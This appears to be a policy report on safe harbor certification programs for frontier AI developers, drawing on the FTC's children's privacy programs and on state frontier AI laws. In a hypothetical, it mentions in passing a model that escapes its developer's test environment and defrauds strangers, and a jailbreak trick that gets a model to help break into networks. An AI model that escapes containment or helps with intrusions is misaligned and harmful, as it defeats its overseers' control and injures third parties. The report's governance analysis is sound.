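# Government-approved safe harbor programs for frontier AI

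## What a government-approved safe harbor program is

A government-approved safe harbor program regulates an industry by giving some legal protection to firms that meet a written set of requirements. A private organization applies the requirements, and a public agency approves both the requirements and the organization. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission already approves such programs for children's online privacy. Since 2025, scholars and legislators have proposed extending the idea to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

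### The parts of a program

A safe harbor is legal protection that a firm gets by meeting stated conditions. Any government-approved safe harbor program rests on a legal duty that the firm would owe anyway. That duty may be detailed, such as a list of things a website must do before it collects a child's data. It may also be as general as the duty under negligence law to take reasonable care not to injure people. People injured by a company that fails to take reasonable care can sue it for compensation (lawyers call such suits tort claims). Nobody knows exactly what reasonable care means for a company that trains AI models, and a developer may find out only when a jury decides. A safe harbor is most attractive where the duty is vague, because the firm can read in advance what will count as enough.

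The code is the set of written requirements that a certified firm must meet, whoever drafts them. A private body called the program operator assesses firms against the code. American bills call this body a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO) or an independent verification organization (IVO). Certification is the operator's formal finding that a firm, or one of its models, meets the requirements. An approving agency decides whether the operator and its code are good enough, and can later withdraw its approval.

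### One developer's path through a program

In this section's hypothetical example, Northgate is a frontier developer and Ashby is a nonprofit that wants to certify AI companies. The example mostly follows the design in Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the organization behind SB 813, a California bill to establish safe harbor programs. Fathom hoped to run one itself, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators.

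Ashby needs a license before it can certify anyone, so it applies first. It sends the agency its code, its testing methods, its staff's qualifications and its sources of funding. The agency may also ask the public for comments. The children's privacy rule in the eCFR's *Safe harbor programs* requires the Federal Trade Commission to do so and gives it 180 days to decide.

Northgate can now choose whether to join. It applies and gives Ashby its frontier AI framework (a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks), its test results and access to its models. Ashby's engineers find that a well-known trick still gets one model to help break into computer networks. Northgate repairs the safeguard, and Ashby tests it again and issues the certificate. Ball would have the operator repeat the audit every year.

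Some months later, a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues Northgate for negligence. In Ball's design, the safe harbor covers all tort claims that arise from misuse by others, so the suit fails unless the hospital shows that Northgate was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Other forms of protection would change the hospital's chances:

- With an affirmative defense, Northgate defeats the claim if it proves a particular fact. In the first version of SB 813, that fact was simply that the model held a certificate when the injury happened.
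- With a rebuttable presumption, the court starts from the conclusion that Northgate took due care, and the hospital may displace it with contrary evidence.
- With deemed compliance, the authorities treat Northgate as having obeyed the underlying rule because it followed the approved code. How much this matters to the hospital depends on whether private parties can sue under that rule.

Ball's safe harbor is broad, but it would not cover Northgate if the model had escaped from Northgate's own test environment and defrauded strangers, or if someone sued Northgate under a consumer protection statute. In either case, Northgate would face ordinary liability.

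Ashby investigates the break-in and learns that Northgate cut back its monitoring of suspicious use soon after certification. Northgate is slow to restore the monitoring, so Ashby withdraws the certificate, leaving Northgate without protection against future claims. The withdrawal may not help the hospital. Under the first version of SB 813, a certificate protected the developer if it was in force at the time of the injury, even if it was later withdrawn.

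The agency then reviews Ashby's conduct. If Ashby had ignored signs of trouble, the agency can revoke its license. In Ball's design, every developer that Ashby certified then immediately loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient operator, since each could lose protection because of another's carelessness.

### Between self-regulation and direct regulation

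An arrangement like this is a form of co-regulation, in which private bodies write or apply rules under a law and a public agency approves and supervises them. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulatory forms* places co-regulation on a continuum of government oversight. At one end is self-regulation, where an industry writes its own rules and enforces them alone, as Australian advertisers do. At the other end, the state writes and applies the rules, as Australia does in classifying films. Australian broadcasting lies between the two. Industry groups develop codes for radio and television under a statute, and a public regulator monitors the codes and handles complaints that broadcasters have not resolved.

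The commission also describes a weaker arrangement, quasi-regulation, in which the government pressures firms without making a law. For example, three Australian internet providers agreed to block a list of web addresses hosting child abuse material while the government was proposing to make filtering compulsory.

Much of what frontier developers do about safety began as self-regulation. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) classifies their voluntary safety commitments this way, along with their cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The European Union has since moved towards co-regulation with an approved code of practice. Under a provision of the EU's AI Act quoted by METR, an AI evaluation group, a developer that does not adhere to the code must show another adequate means of compliance.

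*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of getting developers to protect their systems from theft and misuse. It predicts that government-enforced standards would provide the most security and burden industry the most, while self-regulation would do the least of both. It places industry-led certification nearer the weak end of this range. Firms have little reason to join beyond their reputations, so the certifying body may soften its requirements to attract them. These are judgments based on seven American compliance regimes and on interviews, and they concern only security, but the problem with voluntary certification seems general. A safe harbor gives firms a stronger reason to join, but they can still leave, so an operator that wants to keep them has to make the code worth the burden of complying.

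### Two things that resemble a safe harbor program

Under a mandatory audit, a private assessor also examines the developer, but the developer gets no legal protection for passing. For example, Illinois's SB 315, which the state legislature passed in May 2026, requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). This is a compliance audit, in which the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor goes further and judges whether the developer's framework and safeguards reduce risk enough. A state can make either kind of check compulsory, and then it has no need to offer anything in exchange. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in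 September 2026, neither compels assessments nor shields developers from liability. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework for independent assessments.

In AI policy, "safe harbor" can also mean protection for outsiders who test AI systems in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) calls on Congress to provide this protection. It argues that leading companies' terms of service prohibit much safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or even a lawsuit. HackerOne, which runs rewards programs for people who find software flaws, has since drawn up a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for companies to adopt (CyberScoop, 2026). A certification program instead protects the developer from people who say it harmed them, and supporters of one kind of safe harbor may not support the other.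 When NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, asked for comments on AI accountability, few respondents discussed safe harbors. A number of them favored protecting researchers, and some doubted that AI companies should have protection for harms their systems cause, according to the agency's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024).

### The case for and the case against

Supporters first point to how quickly AI is changing. Senator McNerney wanted standards from independent experts "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology", and academics who backed the 2025 bill argued that the pace makes AI hard for traditional agencies to regulate. Ball adds that private operators can specialize, build new testing tools and compete to find better methods. Legal protection gives developers a reason to take part voluntarily, which matters where a legislature will not pass a mandate. According to Fathom's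 co-founder Andrew Freedman in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), the arrangement leaves "less risk than the industry standard", though some risk remains.

A coalition of technology and children's groups told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the 2025 bill would "privatize government regulatory authority" with too little direction from lawmakers. In its analysis, the committee warned of a race to the bottom, since operators that compete for clients have a reason to lower their standards. It also gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but deploys the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill as first written, the pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer unless the misconduct was intentional.

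The two sides disagree most sharply about what the legal protection adds. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company can already tell a court that it followed a good private standard, and the court can take that into account. On this view, a shield matters mainly when the standard is poor. Ball answers that most tort cases settle or are dismissed, so courts produce few precedents, and those few would come from judges and juries with no particular expertise in AI. A developer does gain from knowing the rules before it releases a model, but the public gains only if the code asks for more than the developer would have done anyway. A UK government review of evidence on self- and co-regulation found that involving firms in a program's design can bring in valuable expertise, but that giving them too much influence may lower standards.

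### What frontier AI adds

There are very few frontier AI firms to certify. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed federal framework, counted roughly five frontier labs and suggested that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that a few firms starting a few projects a year can hardly support a competitive market of private regulators. This is a serious problem for Ball's design, which relies on competition among several operators. Having so few firms also makes the threat to revoke an operator's license less credible. If one operator certifies most frontier labs, revoking its license would remove protection from much of the industry at once, so the agency might well hesitate.

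Developers were also updating their models almost weekly by 2025, according to Ball, so a certificate for one version may soon describe a system that nobody uses. Ball therefore favors regulating the company, including its internal practices and all its models. California's legislators instead amended the 2025 bill so that operators would certify specific models and applications. Operators that do this need a rule for deciding which updates require a new assessment.

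Safety tests are still immature. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, supports rewarding developers for safety work but concedes that many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a more capable model can look like a safer one. Industry groups opposing another California audit bill called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but settled methods are scarce, and a certificate can be no more reliable than the tests behind it. Arbel hopes that incentives offered now will improve the tests and establish practices that courts later treat as reasonable care.

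Finally, the worst harms could exceed what a developer could pay. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage might be many times the company's worth. Liability therefore deters such disasters less than it should, and protection from it is a weaker incentive than it seems. Much of what a developer gains from broad protection may be relief from smaller, more likely claims, such as the hospital's. Ball offers a variant that limits the full safe harbor to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, with weaker protection or none above it. Someone would then have to estimate the damage before a trial had established it.

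### The decisions a designer faces

Someone drafting a program for frontier developers has six main choices to make, and the earlier ones limit the later ones:

1. **The legal duty.** Protection has value only against an obligation that developers already have or that a new law creates.
2. **The protection.** The designer chooses its form, the claims it covers and the conduct that forfeits it.
3. **The program operator.** The agency needs criteria for approving an operator, and grounds for removing one that it can use in practice.
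4. **The code.** Someone has to write it, at a level of detail that developers can follow and assessors can check, and revise it as models change.
5. **The test of conformity.** The operator needs enough access and skill to check a developer's conduct, and the designer must decide whether it also judges the adequacy of the safeguards.
6. **The defenses against capture.** Capture is the bending of an agency, code or operator towards the interests of the firms it oversees. The risk is plain where those firms pay for their own certification and employ many of the people who understand the technology.

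## The record in children's online privacy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has approved safe harbor programs for children's websites since 2001, so designers of a similar program for frontier AI have about 25 years of experience to draw on. The programs operate under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998. The FTC's rule under the act covers companies that run websites or apps directed to children under 13, and companies that know their other sites or apps are collecting personal information from such children. These companies must tell parents what they collect and get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it. They must also keep the information secure and delete it when they no longer need it. A company can meet these duties on its own or join a private program that the FTC has approved.

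### How the safe harbor works

Section 312.11 of the rule, as it stands in the eCFR, governs the programs. An organization that wants to run one sends the FTC the full text of its guidelines, a comparison of each relevant provision of the rule with the matching guideline, and an explanation of its business model and the technology it will use to assess members. The FTC then asks for public comment. When Aristotle International applied in 2011, the comment period ran from late June to mid-August, and the commissioners approved the program 4-0 in 2012, according to the FTC.

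The applicant has to satisfy three criteria:

1. Its guidelines must give children substantially the same protection as the rule, or more.
2. It must have an effective and mandatory way of assessing members independently, including a comprehensive review of each member at least once a year.
3. It must discipline members that break the guidelines. It can do so by publishing the actions it takes, compensating consumers, having violators pay the US Treasury, referring repeat violators to the FTC, or doing something equally effective.

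A program can meet the third criterion with any one of its options, so it does not have to refer repeat violators to the FTC. It must still send the FTC an annual report that summarizes its assessments and describes its disciplinary actions. It must also keep complaints, disciplinary records and assessment results for three years in case the FTC asks for them. The program needs FTC approval to change its guidelines, and the FTC can revoke the program's approval if the guidelines, or the way the program applies them, do not meet the rule's requirements.

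Members that follow the approved guidelines are deemed to comply with the main provisions of the rule. On paper, this protection is narrower than it was in the first version of SB 813, because membership alone is not enough. A member that breaks the guidelines can still face an FTC case, but before opening one, the FTC considers the company's history in the program, whether it fixed the problem and whether the program disciplined it.

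In practice members can expect more leniency than that. When the FTC approved Aristotle, it said that a program's own review and discipline would in most circumstances replace a formal FTC investigation. Programs sell membership on this basis. kidSAFE's *FTC Approved COPPA Safe Harbor*, a page for prospective members, advertises "deemed compliance" and help shielding them from FTC fines.

The protection covers only the COPPA rule, so a company can still face claims under other laws. It also doesn't cover a company that falsely claims to be a member, as the FTC alleged the games company Miniclip did. Parents cannot sue under COPPA, because Congress left enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. A COPPA certificate therefore affects how regulators treat a company, whereas the liability shield Ball proposed for AI developers would stop injured people from recovering damages.

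### Few members and one removal

TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, won approval for its children's program in 2001, according to JD Supra. It was among the first. PRIVO followed in 2004, Aristotle in 2012 and kidSAFE in February 2014. By March 2018 there were seven programs. The other three were iKeepSafe, the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) and the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which rates video games by age.

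Few companies seem to have joined the safe harbor programs. FTC staff estimated that about 6,140 companies were subject to the children's privacy rule in 2025, when the agency amended it (*Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, 2025). Membership is harder to establish because programs did not have to publish member lists until that year. *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) cites an April 2017 disclosure by TRUSTe's chief executive that TRUSTe had certified only 20 companies for COPPA. Even if each of today's six programs had ten times that many members, they would cover only about a fifth of the companies subject to the rule.

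Companies may have stayed out of the programs because they faced little risk of enforcement and so had little reason to pay for protection from it. Reyes and colleagues describe the FTC's cases against app developers up to that point as isolated incidents.

The FTC removed a program from its approved list for the first time in August 2021. Earlier that year, FTC staff had warned Aristotle, which ran the program, that it might not be monitoring its members sufficiently. Aristotle's answer did not satisfy them, and they told the company they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on June 1, before the commissioners had to decide, and the FTC announced the removal on August 4. Companies that had paid Aristotle to certify them could no longer receive favorable treatment on that basis.

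Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the organization that supervises them. In its announcement, the FTC did not describe any harm to children or say how many members Aristotle had failed to monitor. The FTC was able to force Aristotle's program out, but only after nine years, and outsiders can't easily judge from the announcement whether it acted late.

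### What investigators found at TRUSTe

TRUSTe had been in trouble twice by then, and it kept its approval both times. In November 2014, it settled FTC charges over its privacy seals, including the children's seal. TRUSTe said on its website that it rechecked every seal holder each year, but the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also given clients wording that described it as a nonprofit, and did not make them correct this after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000. For its children's program, it agreed to report to the FTC in more detail and to keep records for ten years.

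The figure of 1,000 counts missed reviews, and one company could account for several of them, according to a correction to *F.T.C. Penalizes TRUSTe, a Web Privacy Certification Company* (Wyatt, 2014). TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said that 90 percent of clients with multiyear contracts had signed for two years, and that TRUSTe had reviewed them every other year. The case is good evidence that a program operator can skip its central task for years before a regulator acts, but it does not show whether the missing reviews would have found violations.

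In September 2016, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, settled with four companies whose children's websites had let outside firms track visitors. Viacom agreed to pay $500,000, Mattel $250,000 and JumpStart $85,000, according to *Companies Settle with New York to Stop Tracking Children Online* (Chang, 2016). Hasbro, the fourth company, took part in an FTC-approved program and paid nothing, though it agreed, like the others, to scan its sites regularly. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications* identified the program as TRUSTe's.

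In April 2017, the attorney general settled with TRUSTe itself. The Madison County Courier's *Failures Left Visitors To Popular Children's Websites Vulnerable To Illegal Tracking Technology* reprints his announcement in full. TRUSTe scanned clients' websites for trackers, but in many cases it left out most or all of the children's pages. It often failed to give clients relevant results, including some of the trackers it had found, so they could not check them. When clients said a tracker was lawful, TRUSTe took their word for it. TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to scan a substantial part of each client's children's pages, disclose every tracker it found and decide for itself whether each one broke the rule.

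These findings show what the reviews consisted of, and so how a certified site could break the rule without anyone noticing. They cover only an older version of one program. Babel said the investigation concerned the period before the FTC's settlement became final in March 2015, and that TRUSTe had already started to change its process.

Hasbro's treatment shows how poor assessment undermines a safe harbor. A company in its position can fairly say that it paid a government-approved assessor and relied on the result. But Hasbro's sites had the same kind of problem as the other three companies' sites, and its assessor, TRUSTe, had not done the work that was supposed to justify the leniency. The three companies without safe harbor protection paid a total of $835,000, while Hasbro paid no penalty and TRUSTe paid $100,000.

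### Whether certified apps behave better

Reyes and colleagues tested whether certified companies that make children's apps generally behave better than others, which an investigation into one program cannot show. They ran 5,855 free Android apps from the Designed for Families section of Google's store, whose developers had all agreed to comply with COPPA. A modified version of Android recorded each time an app accessed sensitive data, and a second tool captured what the app sent over the internet. Software tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes. An app that sent a child's location in response to random taps could not have obtained verifiable consent from a parent. Roughly 57 percent of the apps showed a potential violation.

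Only CARU and kidSAFE listed what they had certified, so the researchers identified certified apps by searching for seals, verification links and mentions in privacy policies. They found 237 free apps across the seven programs. The table compares the results for these apps with those for the whole collection.

| What the app did | Certified apps (237) | Children's apps overall (5,855) |
|---|---|---|
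| Sent GPS coordinates | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Sent an email address | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Collected the address or name of the Wi-Fi hotspot, which can reveal location | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Sent location or contact information of any kind without consent | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| Sent identifiers to advertising or analytics firms whose own terms bar use in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |

Reyes and colleagues concluded that certified apps were not appreciably better than the rest and might be worse. That is fair for the group as a whole, but the programs differed widely. Ten of TRUSTe's 24 apps sent location or contact information, compared with one of CARU's 66 and one of ESRB's 43, both below the 4.8 percent rate for children's apps overall. TRUSTe's 24 apps came from only seven companies, so a few developers reusing the same code could explain much of its poor result. Aristotle, which the FTC removed three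 years later, had only one app in the sample. That app did none of the things the researchers were looking for, so the test gave no reason to expect the removal.

The test also has limits that apply to every program. Random tapping does not get past a login screen or a complicated menu, so the true rates are probably higher in both groups. The software could not account for COPPA's exemptions, and the researchers called their findings potential violations. Apps that display a seal prominently may differ from certified apps that do not. The comparison also did not adjust for the kind of company behind an app. If certified developers tend to be larger businesses that put more advertising software in their apps, those apps could send out more data even if certification had improved them.

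### Adverse selection

Certified firms could also be worse because of adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy firms have the most to gain from a seal and so are the most eager to get one. A famous retailer hardly needs a seal to reassure customers, while an obscure site with bad practices may need one badly. If the certifier checks little, such a site can buy one.

Benjamin Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, looked for this effect among TRUSTe's ordinary seals, which had nothing to do with COPPA. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, begins with a simple condition. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do:

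P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

He took about half a million of the web's most popular sites and rated them with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites, signed up for their emails and installed their downloads. A site did badly if, for example, it sent floods of email or spread spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 (2.5 percent) of the roughly 528,000 others. About 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones, the opposite of what the condition above requires.

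The association could arise because certified sites tend to be complicated commercial ones, which have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore controlled for traffic and type of web address, and repeated the analysis using only sites that offered downloads or email signup forms. The association weakened but remained statistically significant.

Edelman also found signs that the problem had grown. None of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of 1,554 sites in January 2006. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which less trustworthy sites could later exploit until the public noticed. But he had no records of how sites behaved in the 1990s, so he judged the sites on the old lists by their conduct at the time of his study.

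BBBOnLine's competing privacy seal did better, with only three untrustworthy sites among the 287 that held it. With so few sites, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an organization that handles complaints about businesses. This stricter process was slow and built up a backlog, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. This is discouraging for program designers who hope that rigor will win in the market.

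It is unclear how much of this applies to COPPA, because no agency had approved the TRUSTe seal that Edelman studied. SiteAdvisor's ratings also covered behavior, such as heavy emailing, that TRUSTe's requirements did not forbid, so a site could get a poor rating without breaking its promises to TRUSTe. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His results show that a commercial seal can survive for years while attracting untrustworthy applicants. They do not establish that the children's programs attracted such applicants too, though the apps data are consistent with that possibility.

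### The programs' reply

The programs and their defenders answer that critics are using the wrong measure, because a program succeeds when it finds a problem and gets the company to fix it before a child comes to harm. Replying to an early version of Edelman's study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every site it certified had first had to change its policies, practices or website. In a comment below the post, Carolyn Hodge wrote on TRUSTe's behalf that Edelman's job was to weed out the bad guys and TRUSTe's was to make companies change.

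Millar and Marshall, two lawyers who defended the programs after Aristotle's removal, add that companies use the programs to bring up practical difficulties and to work out how the law applies to new technology. They consider the programs' first two decades largely successful and reject the idea that industry funding necessarily destroys independence.

The programs have a point about measurement, because neither Reyes nor Edelman observed the same firms before and after certification, so neither could have detected an improvement. Suppose that 20 percent of a program's apps sent out children's locations before they joined, and 10 percent did afterwards. The program would have halved the rate, but its apps would still send out locations at twice the average rate in the 2018 test.

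But the programs have not supplied the evidence to settle the matter. TRUSTe said that every site had to change something, which could mean rewording a privacy policy as well as removing a tracker. It also said that complaints led to severe sanctions. According to Edelman, however, TRUSTe's own published reports recorded 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe did not conclude in any of those cases that a member had to change anything. TRUSTe pointed to its public expulsion of one company, Gratis Internet. Edelman notes that TRUSTe had investigated complaints about the same company in 2004 and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold 7.2 million users' details despite promising not to.

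An outsider would need to see what assessors found, how serious it was and whether the member corrected it. The FTC considered requiring programs to publish their annual assessments but decided against it, because the assessments may contain confidential business information and it feared that publicity would deter programs from identifying problems. It also accepted ESRB's argument that a program should not have to report every small fault that a member promptly corrects without formal discipline. These concerns are reasonable, since an assessor that must publish everything may record less. But the decision leaves out of the public record the problems found and corrected, which are the successes programs most want to count. Publishing totals by type and severity, without naming members, would avoid part of this problem.

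### The 2025 amendments and what followed

The FTC did require more openness in other ways when it amended the rule in April 2025. Each program must now publish a list of its members and of each website or service it has certified, and update it every six months. The first lists were due by July 21, 2025. ESRB had warned that a list of companies alone could mislead parents into thinking that all of a company's products are certified, so the FTC changed the requirement. The list must also make clear when an app is certified for only one operating system. Anyone who wants to repeat the 2018 test can now start from these lists.

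Other changes give the FTC more information about the programs:

- The annual report must name every member and every certified service, along with members that have left. The first was due by October 22, 2025.
- It must describe the program's business model, including whether the program sells members extra services such as training.
- It must contain copies of complaints about violations of the guidelines. Programs must hand over the complaints they have, but they need not ask members for more.
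- It must explain how the program decides whether to discipline a member, as well as describing each action taken.
- Every three years, starting by April 22, 2028, programs must report on the technology and methods they use to assess members.

The annual review must now expressly cover security as well as privacy. The safe harbor programs disagreed about this. kidSAFE objected that the programs weren't competent to review a company's whole security program and that doing so would raise fees, and ESRB worried about having to become a security auditor. CARU replied that it had been doing such reviews for more than 20 years. The FTC sided with CARU, reasoning that reviewing a small company should cost much less than reviewing a large one.

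The amendments set no minimum standards for assessment tools and add no restrictions on conflicts of interest, though earlier failures had raised questions about both. The FTC declined to set standards because the technology keeps changing, and it expects its staff to notice inadequate tools when they read the programs' reports. When it asked for comments on conflicts of interest, one respondent objected to programs that sell compliance advice to the companies they assess, and another saw a built-in conflict in any program that wants more members. ESRB denied that the conflict was inherent. The FTC concluded that better reporting would be enough, so the amendments do not stop programs from selling other services to the companies they assess. PRIVO, for instance, offers consulting and parental consent tools alongside certification.

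It is too early to tell whether the new reports have improved supervision. The FTC's children's privacy page lists recent actions against companies that handle children's data, including a $10 million settlement with Disney and a case against the robot toy maker Apitor. None of the actions or announcements listed there from 2025 and early 2026 concerns approving or removing a program. In the 2025 rule, FTC staff expected at most one new program over the following three years.

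The FTC created another "safe harbor" in February 2026 that is easily confused with the certification programs. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Won't Bring Privacy Cases Over Age Verification Tech* (2026) describes the agency's announcement that it would not pursue companies that collect children's data without parental consent solely to verify age. No private body certifies companies under this policy.

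### What carries over to frontier AI

The most directly transferable lesson is that assessors need to be checked themselves. TRUSTe's work for children's websites was fairly simple because it had software that could scan a page for trackers, but it left out the pages that mattered and took clients' word for the rest. Assessors of frontier developers have a harder job and less reliable tests, and they may depend just as much on their clients' fees. Reading a program operator's reports is therefore unlikely to be enough. The agency would need to repeat a sample of the assessments itself or pay someone independent to do so.

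AI developers would be harder to check this way. Reyes and colleagues could examine about 1,000 apps a day with eight phones, without needing anyone's permission. Outsiders can probe a released AI model in a similar way, but they cannot see how a developer protects its models from theft, what it does with models it has not released or how closely it watches for misuse. If an assessor neglected these practices, outside researchers would be unlikely to notice. A program for frontier AI would have to give the agency a legal right to inspect these practices itself.

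The COPPA rule also gives the FTC a standard for judging programs, because it sets out the duties and an applicant must match its guidelines to them provision by provision. No settled rule of comparable detail covers most of what people want from frontier developers. An agency could check that an AI code was complete and clearly written, but to decide whether the code was strict enough, the agency would have to form its own view of how much risk is acceptable. Deemed compliance also depends on having a rule, since a developer can't be treated as obeying one that doesn't exist.

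No agency could review thousands of websites every year, so it makes sense for the FTC to let private programs do some of the work, even if few companies have joined them. This common argument for delegation mostly doesn't apply to frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. The case for private assessors then depends on their having better expertise than the government can hire. When Aristotle's program closed, its members also had six others to choose from, whereas frontier developers might have one or none.

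Adverse selection would probably take a different form in frontier AI. The leading developers are already well known, so a seal would help their reputations less than it helped an obscure website's in 2006. The legal protection would attract them instead, and broad protection is worth most to the developer that expects the most claims. A demanding assessment could keep a careless developer out or make it improve, but with a lenient one, the program would give its largest benefit to the least deserving company. COPPA's record cannot show how strong this effect would be, because its safe harbor has never shielded participants from lawsuits by the people they harmed.

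## Finding a legal duty for the program to rest on

A safe harbor is worth only as much to a developer as the legal exposure it removes. The children's privacy programs attracted few companies, perhaps because the FTC so rarely enforced the rule behind them. A frontier developer deciding whether to join a program would make roughly this calculation:

value of a certificate = expected legal losses without it − expected legal losses with it − cost of certification

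Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical developer, sees a 10 percent chance each year of paying a $1 million penalty. A certificate that removed the whole risk would save it $100,000 a year on average, which might not pay for one specialist to assess its models. If Northgate instead saw a 1 percent chance each year of a $2 billion court judgment, removing that risk would be worth $20 million a year.

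As of December 2026, three states have laws specifically for frontier developers. The federal government has no such statute but has blocked models. People injured by AI can also sue under ordinary tort law.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides when a model's capabilities have become dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send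 the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including when it breaks its own framework.

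The frameworks concern only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. A break-in at one hospital, like the one in Northgate's example, would rarely cause that much harm.

SB 53 lets developers design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, traces this approach to an earlier expert report for California's governor. The law is a weak basis for a safe harbor because each developer largely writes the rule it must obey. A company can reduce its exposure by promising less. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which complies with a framework that describes its practices only in cursory and general terms. Joining a demanding program could increase a developer's exposure.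 If Northgate wrote Ashby's code into its framework and then fell short, California could fine it for breaking a promise that a less ambitious competitor never made.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can add reporting and publication requirements. The final version also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The lower penalties give developers less reason to seek protection from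 the act. The smallest company subject to them has $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission an annual audit start a year later. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an auditor with expertise in frontier safety examines the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act. The auditor explains any deviations and recommends improvements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send it to the state.

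Passing the audit earns no legal protection, so the audit cannot replace a safe harbor. A program operator could perhaps combine the Illinois audit with its own assessment, if it met the act's conditions on competence and conflicts of interest. That would lower the cost of certification but would not increase the legal protection the certificate provides.

### Whether an approved code could stand in for these duties

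None of the three laws accepts a private certificate as proof of compliance, but each lets the state designate a federal standard that developers may follow instead of some or all of the state's requirements.

| Law | In force | Maximum penalty | What a designated federal standard can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | Incident reporting |
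| RAISE Act (New York) | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Incident reporting, though New York still gets copies |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The whole act, if the federal standard requires equivalent audits |

In California, the standard must be a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can tell the state that it will meet the federal standard, and the state then deems it compliant as long as it does. A developer that fails to meet the federal standard also violates the state law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the final RAISE Act, contains nearly the same clause.

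The Illinois clause is the most useful to program designers. Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer that met a designated federal standard would count as complying with the entire act. The standard would have to address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the final law kept the audit condition. Following a private operator's code could therefore satisfy the Illinois duties if a federal agency adopted the code as a regulation or guidance and made audits part of it. A purely voluntary federal program might not qualify, because the standard has to require the audits.

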